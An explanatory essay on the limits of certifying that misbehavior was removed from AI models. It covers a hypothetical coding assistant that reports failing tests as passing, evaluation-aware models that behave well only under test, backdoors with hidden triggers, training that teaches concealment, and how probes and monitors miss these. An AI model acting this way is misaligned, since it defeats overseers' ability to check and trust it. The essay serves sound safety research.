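# Can any finite set of detectors certify that a misbehavior was removed from an AI model?

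## What a certificate of removal would have to show

Developers often find that an AI model misbehaves, for example by leaking private data or lying about its own work. They train the model further or edit its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and then check whether the misbehavior is gone, using methods such as test prompts and tools that examine the model's internal state. A certificate of removal would be evidence that guarantees the misbehavior is gone, or that bounds the chance it survived, under assumptions stated in advance. Whether a finite set of checks can provide such evidence depends on what the certificate has to show.

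Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, a language model that edits a customer's program, runs the program's tests and reports the outcome. Customers notice that it sometimes reads a failing test and writes that all tests pass. The company retrains it and then runs five detectors:

- a test suite of a thousand programming tasks, each with a test that is bound to fail, after which a script compares the assistant's report with the test log;
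- a judge, meaning a second language model that reads transcripts of real sessions and flags false reports;
- a monitor that reads the reasoning the assistant writes out before it acts;
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property, here dishonesty, from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word;
- an audit by specialists who have the weights and look for whatever part of the network produced the false reports.

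All five find nothing.

The company is invented, but real coding agents do behave this way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI oversight lab Transluce, reports on some 8,600 real coding sessions judged by a language model. The judge found severe overselling, which includes reading a failing test and then reporting success, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from the lab's own work.

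A detector is any procedure that examines a model's outputs, reasoning or internals and reports whether a given misbehavior is present. Its miss rate is the probability that it fails to report a misbehavior that is present. The test suite and the judge are black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs. The probe and the audit are white-box inspections, which may also use weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes more levels of access. On its scale, a probe needs only "grey-box" access, because it uses activations but does not need the weights.

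Removal means that the assistant no longer misreports tests on any input in a stated range. Concealment, whether intended or not, means that it still can, but the detectors in use no longer detect it. A surviving misbehavior can be a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only on particular inputs, called triggers. For example, an assistant with a backdoor might report honestly in every repository except those that contain a file with a certain name.

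### Refuting removal and establishing it

If the log of even one session shows a failing test that the assistant reported as passing, the misbehavior has not been removed, however well the assistant behaves elsewhere. No single session can show that removal succeeded, because removal is a claim about every input in the range, and even a thousand honest reports cover only a thousand inputs.

Dijkstra (1970) described this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The number of possible inputs is finite, but testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its owner needs all of them to be right because nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up. Dijkstra concluded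 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

Taken literally, that is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input is a proof when there are few enough of them, and that tests prove correctness for the inputs tested. A coding assistant has far too many possible inputs to try them all, since each one is a whole repository together with a customer's instructions.

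*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem." It distinguishes evidence of what a system can do from evidence of what nobody can make it do, and evidence about the average case from evidence about the worst case. A high test score blurs both distinctions. An assistant that reports honestly in 99.9% of sessions has an excellent average, but the claim of removal depends on the other 0.1%. Navaie grants that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, but draws a comparison with clinical trials, which also cannot cover every patient and still make claims about a drug easier to check and contest.

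Even refuting a claim of removal requires an agreed rule for what counts as the misbehavior. The coding assistant is an easy case, because its report can be checked against the test log. Overselling in general is harder to judge. In one worked example from Transluce's rubric, an assistant listed a navigation link as verified although the page was behind a login and the assistant could not see it. The rubric treats this as a tough call that repeated judging would decide both ways. The same difficulty limits proofs of removal. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) can certify the removal only of skills defined by a computable rule, and they concede that real harms often have no such rule. They also prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify removal.

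### Sound procedures, and useless ones

A test procedure is sound if it never approves a model in which the misbehavior survives. The term comes from software verification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines an algorithm as sound if every property it declares true is true. A complete algorithm recognizes every true property. Soundness rules out only missed violations, so a sound verifier may still raise false alarms, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes.

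That makes soundness alone very easy to achieve. If the company rejects every model it trains, including a perfectly honest one, it never approves a bad one. *Motivations for static analysis*, a set of notes on automatic program checking, makes the same point about a checker that rejects every program. Uddin and colleagues therefore ask for a procedure that is sound and also nontrivial, meaning that it approves at least one model that has really lost the skill. A procedure can meet that minimum and still be far from complete. One of their own methods, bound propagation, computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output across a whole set of inputs. It never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to certify a true one because the limits are too loose.

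A sound proof also applies only to the object it describes. *No Soundness in the Real World* constructs cases where a proof about a network with exact arithmetic does not hold for the deployed program, which rounds its numbers. Uddin and colleagues guard against this on their smaller models by proving each claim with a margin well above the rounding error.

None of the company's five detectors is sound in this sense, because each can fail to flag a model that still misreports test results. A negative result is therefore evidence of removal, but how strong that evidence is depends on the detector's miss rate.

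### Three strengths of certificate

The strongest certificate would show that the assistant never reports a failing test as passing, whatever a customer types and whatever the repository contains. Dijkstra wanted the same coverage of all inputs for the multiplier, and thought the only hope was to stop treating the circuit as a black box and reason from its structure.

A weaker certificate covers every input in a stated region *R*. In the notation of Uddin and colleagues, an edited network *g* has an output *g*_A that is positive when skill A fires, so a certificate of removal over *R* is a proof that *g*_A(*x*) ≤ 0 for every *x* in *R*. In the exact version of the method, a solver searches *R* for an input that violates this condition and either finds one, which refutes removal, or proves that none exists. For the coding assistant, *R* might be all repositories in one programming language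 with at most ten tests, under one fixed set of instructions, in which case the certificate would not cover a repository with eleven tests. A language model's output is also partly random, so a claim about every input has to fix the random choices or bound the probability of a false report on each input separately.

A probabilistic certificate over a stated distribution of inputs is weaker still. *Lumos* (2025), which describes a system for certifying language models, explains how to produce one. The tester draws *N* prompts independently from the distribution and counts the *k* on which the model behaves well. A standard formula then uses *N* and *k* to calculate an interval that contains the true rate of good behavior with, say, 95% confidence. The resulting claim has the form "on prompts like these, the assistant reports honestly at least 99% of the time."

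"Prompts like these" can include hostile ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies a judge, a model that grades other models' outputs, on a collection of attempts to break a model's safety training. The guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes, so a new version of the model being graded, different sampling settings or a different mix of prompts each requires a new calculation on newly labelled data. In Transluce's figures, severe overselling was about eighteen times as common in the public sessions as in the lab's own, so a certificate based on the lab's sessions would have misled anyone who applied it to the public ones.

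A regional certificate implies a failure rate of zero under every distribution confined to the region. But a certificate of a low failure rate under one distribution does not imply a regional certificate. If the assistant has the file-name backdoor and the file turns up in one session in a hundred million, a certificate that the assistant misreports tests in fewer than one session in a thousand could be true even though the backdoor still works every time somebody creates the file.

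### Why a detector stays silent

Tests sometimes miss a misbehavior by chance, because it survives on only a few inputs and the tests happen to use others. Uddin and colleagues looked for such cases among 160 small networks with four or five input variables, which they had trained in the ordinary way and then edited to remove a skill. Three of the edited networks passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random inputs, but a solver then found an input for each on which the skill was intact. The regions where the skill survived had not been planted deliberately, and they took up less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

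Optimization pressure arises when developers use a detector's results to train, edit or select the model. If the company retrains its assistant until the probe stops flagging it, training favors any change that prevents a flag. The assistant could start reporting honestly, or it could keep reporting falsely in a way the probe no longer detects. OpenAI similarly warns in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that trying to train out scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, may simply teach a model to scheme more carefully.

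The study behind that post, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), shows how hard the two outcomes are to tell apart. Apollo and OpenAI trained two models to follow written rules against covert action. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in its o4-mini. Over the same training, the share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and further experiments on o3 established that such reasoning itself lowers the rate of covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing the test, and it is impossible to tell how much from the headline rates alone.

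The third source of misses is deliberate hiding, by an attacker or by the model itself. An attacker may plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering open weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an auditor who has to certify such a model without knowing the trigger or the behavior it sets off. A model deliberately hides its misbehavior if it recognizes an evaluation and behaves well in order to pass.

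Each kind of evidence rests on an assumption about which of these is at work. The interval computed from a thousand sampled sessions accounts for chance in the sampling, but it applies to customers' sessions only if the assistant behaves the same way in them as in the test sessions. A probe's miss rate is usually measured on models that nobody trained against the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports an internal readout that can find knowledge a model does not reveal, but it excludes models trained to defeat the readout from its safety claim because such training can succeed. Proofs that some backdoor will escape every test of a certain kind typically assume that an attacker can design the backdoor freely.

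Many disputes over clean results come from mixing these assumptions. One person cites a thousand honest sessions, another replies that an attacker could have planted a trigger none of them contained, and both are correct. They disagree about whether anyone had the means and motive to plant it, and neither the sessions nor the theorem is evidence about that. In practice, an attacker's work and the developers' own optimization pressure can also combine to hide a misbehavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* notes earlier experiments in which adversarial training, meant to remove a planted backdoor, could instead teach the model to hide its trigger.

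### What the model does and what it contains

The test suite checks the assistant's behavior, while the audit looks for the mechanism in the network that produced the false reports. Removal can target either the behavior or the mechanism, and removing one does not guarantee that the other is gone.

The same behavior can come from different mechanisms. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. They tested whether a language model's honesty had a similar cause. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences.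 The documents had little effect on how honestly a version from early in the model's training behaved, but a large effect on a late version. A coding assistant like the late version could pass all thousand tasks in the suite because it expects a grader to check the log, and then misreport a test once it expects no check.

Research on "machine unlearning", the attempt to make a trained model forget something, shows the same split. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for one exact guarantee, that after the deletion the model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch without the deleted data. Many published evaluations check only that the model no longer gives the old answers to a set of questions, so a model that refuses every question passes. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a paraphrase, a little further training or rounding the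 weights to save memory brought back supposedly forgotten material.

Removing the examples of a behavior from the training data also may not remove the behavior. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalize beyond their data. The coding company could delete every transcript in which a programmer misreports a test, retrain from scratch, and still end up with an assistant that misreports tests because its training rewarded reports of success.

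Uddin and colleagues measured this difference in their toy networks. They proved that the skill's output stayed below its threshold, and they also computed how far that output could move when only the forbidden part of the input changed. On one network, the edit cut this influence from 22 to under 0.001. On another, whose parts they had deliberately tangled together, the edit provably removed the skill, but the influence fell only from 63 to 10. The second network never shows the skill in the certified region, but it still responds to the input that used to trigger it. This doesn't affect a customer who runs that exact network inside that region, but a company that plans to train it further has less assurance, because the certificate covers only the weights the solver checked.

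## Proofs about testing what a model does

Two of the coding company's five detectors, the test suite and the judge, examine only what the assistant writes and does. Several theorems published in 2026 limit what such black-box tests can establish, however well designed. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model and the tester, and how much it matters in practice depends mostly on how well those assumptions fit the actual model and tester.

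### A pocket between the test points

Uddin and colleagues prove their impossibility result, Proposition 3, for small networks with a single hidden layer. Each unit in that layer applies a function ρ that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input is a point in a continuous box, and the network has skill A at that input when its output for A is positive. The edit is ablation, which switches off a chosen group of units.

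The proposition applies to any finite set of test points in the region where the skill should be gone, and to any fraction δ of that region's volume, however small. For each such choice, there is a network that had the skill as specified before the edit and shows no trace of it at any test point afterward, but the skill still works on some part of the region that makes up less than δ of its volume. The edit also leaves a second skill, B, fully intact, so a check for collateral damage also passes.

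An example with one input *x* between 0 and 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the tester tries eleven points: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three units that the edit missed produce a "tent" in the gap between 0.5 and 0.6:

tent(*x*) = 100 × [ρ(*x* − 0.51) − 2ρ(*x* − 0.55) + ρ(*x* − 0.59)]

Below 0.51 all three terms are zero. Between 0.51 and 0.55 only the first term is active, and the function rises to 100 × 0.04 = 4. Between 0.55 and 0.59 the second term is also active, and the function falls back to zero at the same rate. From 0.59 onward the three slopes, 100, −200 and 100, sum to zero, so the function stays at zero. The edited network outputs this tent-shaped function minus 2.

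| *x* | tent(*x*) | edited output for skill A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (tested) | 0 | −2 |
| 0.52 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 4 | +2 |
| 0.58 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.60 (tested) | 0 | −2 |

The tester reads −2 at all eleven points and concludes that the skill is gone, but it survives between 0.53 and 0.57, or 4% of the interval. Making the tent a hundred times narrower and steeper shrinks the surviving region to 0.04% of the interval without changing the tester's readings. Before the edit, a separate group of units outweighed the constant −2 and produced the skill across its whole region. The edit switched off that group but left the tent in place.

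The tester fixes the test points first, and the proposition then guarantees that some network passes. No single network passes every finite test, because a test point inside its pocket would expose it. Adding *x* = 0.55 catches the network above, but another network has its tent between 0.5 and 0.55. More points make the gaps smaller, but any finite number of points leaves gaps.

### Testers who adapt

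People who probe a model for weaknesses usually choose each question based on earlier answers rather than work through a fixed list. Uddin and colleagues extend the result to such testers in a corollary, as long as the procedure is deterministic, meaning that the same answers so far always lead to the same next question and, at the end, the same verdict.

Suppose such a procedure examines a network that really has lost the skill, asks 500 questions and approves it. If we then add a tent to that network, in a gap that contains none of the 500 points, the first question gets the same answer as before, so the procedure asks the same second question, and so on to the end. It therefore approves the altered network too. If the original output never fell below −3, a tent of height 8 is enough to bring the skill back, because it adds at least 4 across the middle half of its base.

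Therefore, no deterministic black-box procedure with finitely many questions can be both sound and nontrivial over a region with nonzero volume. If such a procedure approves any network that has lost the skill, it also approves one that still has it.

### The pockets found in practice

Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network of this kind and tested it on a 201-by-201 grid of inputs and on 300 random inputs. Every test indicated that skill A was gone. A solver that works from the weights proved that skill B was intact, but it also found an input where skill A still fired. That input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

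The three pockets described earlier are more informative than that artificial network because they arose from ordinary training. All three were in networks with four or five inputs, and a search of another 160 networks with two or three inputs found none. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, although a grid does cover a space more thinly as the number of inputs grows. Two million random points all missed the pockets, which supports the upper limit on their size with 95% confidence.

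Random inputs to one of these networks would trigger the surviving skill less than once in 600,000 tries, but somebody with the weights and a solver could find it straight away. How much the pocket matters therefore depends on who chooses the inputs, not just on its volume. The rate of three in 160 also doesn't carry over to language models, which are far larger and are trained and edited quite differently.

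### Where the theorem stops

Proposition 3 proves that bad cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. A company that has tested its assistant thoroughly may well have removed the misbehavior, and the proposition gives no reason to doubt that. But it does rule out a guarantee based on the finite test alone.

The corollary does not apply to testers who choose their questions at random, because the tent can only be placed to avoid questions that are known in advance. A random tester therefore has some chance of hitting the pocket, though it can be very small. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves bounds that cover random and adaptive testers. Suppose a model misbehaves only on a secret, randomly chosen set of triggers that contains any given input with probability ε. Then *m* questions hit a trigger with probability at most *m*ε, however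 the tester chooses them. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a tester who asks 10,000 questions has at most a 10% chance of hitting a trigger.

A model with such rare triggers also misbehaves rarely in use, so this result is less serious than it sounds. In this example, Srivastava's bound on the adaptive tester's average error in estimating the failure rate is only about two in a million. The error can be far larger when triggers are rare in testing but common in use, as snow is for a self-driving car tested mostly in clear weather and then driven in a snowy region. If triggers make up 10% of inputs in real use but one in 100,000 test inputs, a tester who draws 10,000 test inputs can misjudge the failure rate by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. That bound holds for the worst models in the class, which either fail on every trigger and no other input, or never fail.

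The theorem also does not cover white-box inspection, which is why the solver could find the pockets. Even partial knowledge of a network's internals can make a finite test sufficient. In the worked example, the output rises by 100 per unit of *x*. If a tester knew that it could never rise by more than 30 per unit, the eleven readings would be enough. No input is more than 0.05 from a test point, so the output could rise from −2 to at most −0.5. A tester cannot learn such a limit from black-box answers at finitely many points.

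The theorem also requires continuous inputs, but prompts of limited length form a finite, though enormous, set. The argument about adaptive testers still applies to any test that leaves a prompt untried, as long as some possible model differs from the good one only on that prompt.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary language-model tests can fail in a similar way. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares models that were meant to forget something with a model retrained from scratch. A model that only suppressed the answers passed the paper's set of tests in a quarter of the experimental conditions. Under the strictest pass mark, even the retrained model failed in most conditions.

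### Models that recognize an evaluation

In Proposition 3, the surviving misbehavior can be confined to a negligible part of the input space. But it could affect most customer use if the assistant behaves differently whenever it detects that it isn't being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about this case in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The evaluator observes behavior in only a finite set of interactions. The possible models include some whose behavior depends on cues that correlate with being evaluated, such as a standard form of instructions. At least two of these models behave identically in every interaction the evaluation can produce, but differently elsewhere. No test within that evaluation can then distinguish those two models.

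The theorem follows almost directly from the third assumption, since two models that behave identically throughout the evaluation must get the same results in it. It is still useful because it implies that running the same evaluation a million times would reveal exactly how the model behaves under evaluation but nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. Whether the coding assistant behaves differently under evaluation is an empirical question. The assumption that models can respond to cues of evaluation is realistic, given the earlier finding that reasoning about being evaluated lowers o3's rate of covert action.

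The proof does not require intent. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes the safe path only when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. In 100,000 test episodes, the two failed at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. In new layouts, half of which lacked guardrails, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The 48.4% figure follows from how Santos-Grueiro designed the agent, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not measure a risk. Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would have exposed the second agent quickly, but the tester would have needed to guess that guardrails were the cue.

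A second result limits how far behavior can diverge when the cues are weak. If everything the model observes carries *I* nats of information about whether it is under test or in real use, and both are equally likely beforehand, then the frequency of any kind of action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*). For example, if *I* is 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the 0.69 nats that would identify the setting with certainty, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This gives developers a reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. But even with a cue this weak, the sharper inequality from which Santos-Grueiro derives this bound allows a misbehavior that never appears in tests to occur in up to about 1.4% of real sessions. It is also hard to show that *I* is small, because when one classifier fails to separate test prompts from real ones, a better classifier,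 or the model itself, may still succeed.

To show that a language model can fit the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. It gave the intended label on every new prompt as long as this statement kept its original wording. When the statement was reworded, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in all but one of those it was the evaluation label. Modest training can therefore make a model respond differently under evaluation, but this model depended on exact phrases, and a tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

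### Identical behavior that diverges after an update

If the company could observe the assistant's answer to every possible prompt, it would know whether the present version misbehaves. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even this would not show whether the assistant will misbehave after its next update.

Bakman and colleagues start with a list of forbidden outputs for given inputs. A model passes the static test if it produces none of them. It is robust to an update if it still produces none after one gradient step on a given set of training data, whatever the size of the step. A gradient step is a single adjustment of the weights, and ordinary training takes many. The theorem assumes that the network has spare capacity, so that many different settings of its weights compute the same function. It also requires some technical conditions, chiefly that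 the training data contain something for the model to learn and are mathematically related to the forbidden case. The full proof covers only a simple form of training error and an update to the last two layers, but they expect it to extend to other measures of error.

Under these assumptions, for any robust network there is another that behaves identically on every input but produces a forbidden output after one training step. The training data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden topic. Even unlimited black-box testing therefore cannot show which of the two networks the company has. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs that can be hidden in such a network has no fixed limit and can grow in proportion to the network's spare capacity.

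Two networks can behave identically and still respond differently to training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns every input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. After one training step of size 0.01 on an example where the input is 1 and the correct output is 0, the first network multiplies its inputs by 0.98 and the second multiplies them by 0. Training acts on the weights, which can differ between networks that compute the same function, while black-box tests depend only on that function.

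Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They measured behavior before and after one step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. These are the Llama results:

| Measure | Original, before → after | Fragile, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
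| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Recall of "forgotten" facts | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |

The effect did not appear with every update. Only 9.4% of the fragile Llama's replies to the harmful requests were safe after a step on different examples from the same instruction collection, but 92.3% were safe after a step on school mathematics problems. The experiments also do not fully match the theorem, because the fragile models did not behave identically to the originals before the update. On another safety benchmark, the fragile Llama gave 92.9% safe replies and the original 97.0%, so more thorough testing might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues answer that training could also make a fragile model pass any fixed benchmark.

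They do not know whether such extreme fragility ever arises in ordinary training, and the theorem does not show that it is likely. Still, if the coding company's customers fine-tune the assistant on their own code, a clean black-box result for the shipped version guarantees nothing about their versions. Each updated version can be tested, but the result applies only to that version.

### What a detector merges, it cannot certify

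In all these theorems, a model that has lost a misbehavior and one that has kept it, or will regain it, give the same test results. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory on this. Any observer, whether a person, a judge model or a probe, sorts what it observes into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this division the observer's partition. A verdict that depends only on what the observer perceives must be the same for every member of a group. If only some members of a group have a property, the observer cannot certify that property.

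In one of Mahran's examples, a judge grades worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds of solution. A judge that reads only the final answer can distinguish just ten, because it can't tell a solution with valid reasoning from a flawed one with the same answer. It can therefore never certify that the reasoning was valid, however long its grading instructions are.

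Like the evaluator, the model under test has a partition, which groups together the prompts it cannot distinguish. If two prompts in the same group need different answers, the model answers both in the same way and gets at least one wrong, so a test that includes both exposes this. But a model that does notice a difference can ignore it and behave exactly like a less capable model, and then no evaluator who observes only behavior can tell the two models apart. A pass can therefore show that a model makes a distinction, but to conclude from a failure that it cannot, the evaluator must assume that the model is cooperating.

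This result matters less for removal than it may seem. An assistant that perfectly imitates an honest one on every input in the stated range never misreports a test in that range, which is all the company promised its customers. The result does undermine the stronger claim that the assistant has lost the ability to misreport. It also matters when the assistant imitates an honest one only on the inputs the evaluator checks, as with the file-name backdoor, or when an update could end the imitation.

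#### Adding detectors

In the theory, another detector helps exactly when it separates at least one pair of cases that all the existing detectors merge. In the arithmetic example, adding a second judge that reads only the reasoning lets the two judges together distinguish all twenty kinds of solution. A second judge that reads only the final answer, like the first, adds nothing. For the coding company, a judge that compares reports with test logs adds little to a script that does the same on the same tasks. It adds more on real customer sessions, which include situations that the thousand tasks leave out.

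Mahran's condition concerns which cases detectors can separate in principle, and it does not account for random errors. Asking the same judge five times and taking a majority vote may well correct an occasional error, but it will not reveal a distinction that the judge never makes.

The same rule applies to white-box detectors. Suppose a model's internal state consisted of just two numbers and a probe read only the first. States (3, 1) and (3, 7) would give the same reading, even if the second number determined whether the assistant was about to misreport a test result. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but if the readings are the same, the model may still represent them differently. A probe can prove that a distinction is absent only where it preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and even then the proof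 covers only that representation. A practical probe reduces thousands of activations to one score, so many different states produce the same score.

Mahran also asks what a model can hide when it controls one of several sources of evidence. If the model cannot affect the other sources and the evaluator checks them all against each other, the model can hide only differences that appear in none of the other sources. Suppose the assistant controls its report but cannot alter the test program's log. If a test fails and the assistant reports success, the log contradicts the report. But if the assistant deletes the failing test and the log lists only the number of failures, the log shows zero, just as it would for a repaired program, and does not contradict a report of a repair. The evaluator could tell the two cases apart if the log also listed the tests that ran. A longer explanation from the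 assistant would not help, because the assistant controls that too.

#### Agents with memory and randomness

Mahran's formal results assume that an agent always gives the same reply to the same input and carries nothing over from one test to the next. But real coding assistants usually generate their replies partly at random, and many save notes or files that affect later sessions.

An evaluator who can fix the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, can treat randomness as part of the input. Without that control, the evaluator loses some certainty. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two prompts that require different replies. If it gives the first prompt's correct reply with probability *p*, it gives the second prompt's correct reply with probability at most 1 − *p*. The chance that it passes both is therefore at most *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one quarter.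 If the evaluator tries each prompt five times with independent draws, the chance of passing all ten trials is at most one in 1,024. Repeated trials therefore recover most of the lost certainty, provided that the tests include such a pair. Mahran does not calculate how many prompts it would take to find one.

Memory is harder to deal with, because an assistant that remembers earlier sessions could report honestly for the first thousand and then stop. One could treat all earlier sessions as part of each input, but then the same question asked twice counts as two different inputs, and covering all inputs becomes even less realistic. Mahran's theorems do not cover agents with memory.

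The central limit on detectors still holds when assistants make random choices and have memory. If two assistants would produce the same records with the same probabilities, no analysis of those records can tell them apart. These complications do weaken the claim that a capable model can always imitate a less capable one. Mahran's proof shows that a suitable way of responding exists, but not that a given model could compute it or would know enough about the evaluator to try. An evaluator may be able to detect differences left by an imperfect imitation, although a difference alone doesn't show that the model is concealing anything.

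In the theory, an observer either can or cannot tell two cases apart, but real detectors produce scores. If a probe averages 0.50 on honest reports and 0.52 on false ones, a single reading is almost useless for telling them apart, but thousands of readings could be enough. Mahran leaves open how far the results extend to such graded cases, which probably include most pairs that a real probe or judge encounters.

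## Proofs about inspecting a model's weights

The company's probe and its specialists' audit examine the assistant's internals as well as its answers. Such access helped a great deal in small networks, where the solver that used the weights found pockets that two million random inputs had missed. A model's weights and the program that runs them determine everything the model can do, apart from its random choices, so they always contain evidence of a surviving backdoor. An inspector with unlimited time could find it by running the model on every possible prompt.

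Real inspectors have limited time, and cryptography relies on information that is present but would take too long to extract. An encrypted disk contains all its owner's documents, but a thief cannot feasibly read them without the password. Several theorems show that someone can hide a backdoor in a model in much the same way.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can examine the finished model before using it.

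An honest firm runs a training algorithm, Train. A dishonest firm runs another algorithm, Backdoor, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the models Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces.

Suppose a referee flips a fair coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and hands the resulting model to an inspector. The inspector knows both algorithms but not the key, and has to say which one the referee ran. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient inspector does noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows like some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and not like 2ⁿ. Its advantage over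 guessing is noticeable if, as *n* grows, the advantage stays at or above some fixed power of 1/*n*, such as 1/*n*² or 1/*n*³. Two models can differ greatly and still be computationally indistinguishable.

An efficient certification procedure that approves 90% of the honest models therefore also approves very nearly 90% of the backdoored ones, because a noticeable gap between the approval rates would be a way to tell the two apart. Such a procedure can come close to soundness only by rejecting almost every honestly trained model. Uddin and colleagues found a similar dilemma for deterministic black-box tests, but this one also applies to inspectors who choose their tests at random and, in the white-box version, to inspectors who read the weights.

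#### Backdoors in any model

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The proof uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark but nobody else can forge it. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid mark, so a tester without the key cannot feasibly find one.

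Even with access to the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But an inspector might notice the model's signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. An audit could therefore find the backdoor by looking for suspicious mechanisms, even though it would fail to provoke the misbehavior.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is similar in size. By contrast, one training step ruined the fragile networks that Bakman and colleagues constructed.

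#### Backdoors hidden from an inspector with the weights

The white-box theorems are stronger but cover only particular training methods. In one of these, Random Fourier Features, the network has a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the hidden units' outputs. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the method on the client's own data. No efficient inspector can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with access to every weight and all the training data.

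That proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find an unusually short step between two grid points. A similar construction, for a network built from the units ρ described earlier, assumes that the "planted clique" problem is hard. In this problem, somebody secretly adds a group of people who all know one another to a random network of acquaintances, and the task is to detect whether this was done.

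A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data. The model might still contain the backdoor if the proof didn't also cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They also propose ways to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it.

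These theorems refute the general claim that anyone with the weights can find any backdoor. They are much weaker evidence about the coding assistant. A language model also starts from random weights, but training then changes all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that training.

### Flagging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender receives a model together with one particular input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define success through a game:

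1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from some class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but it may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs along with the function's answers, and must accept or reject the input.

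A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins this game with at least that probability against every attacker.

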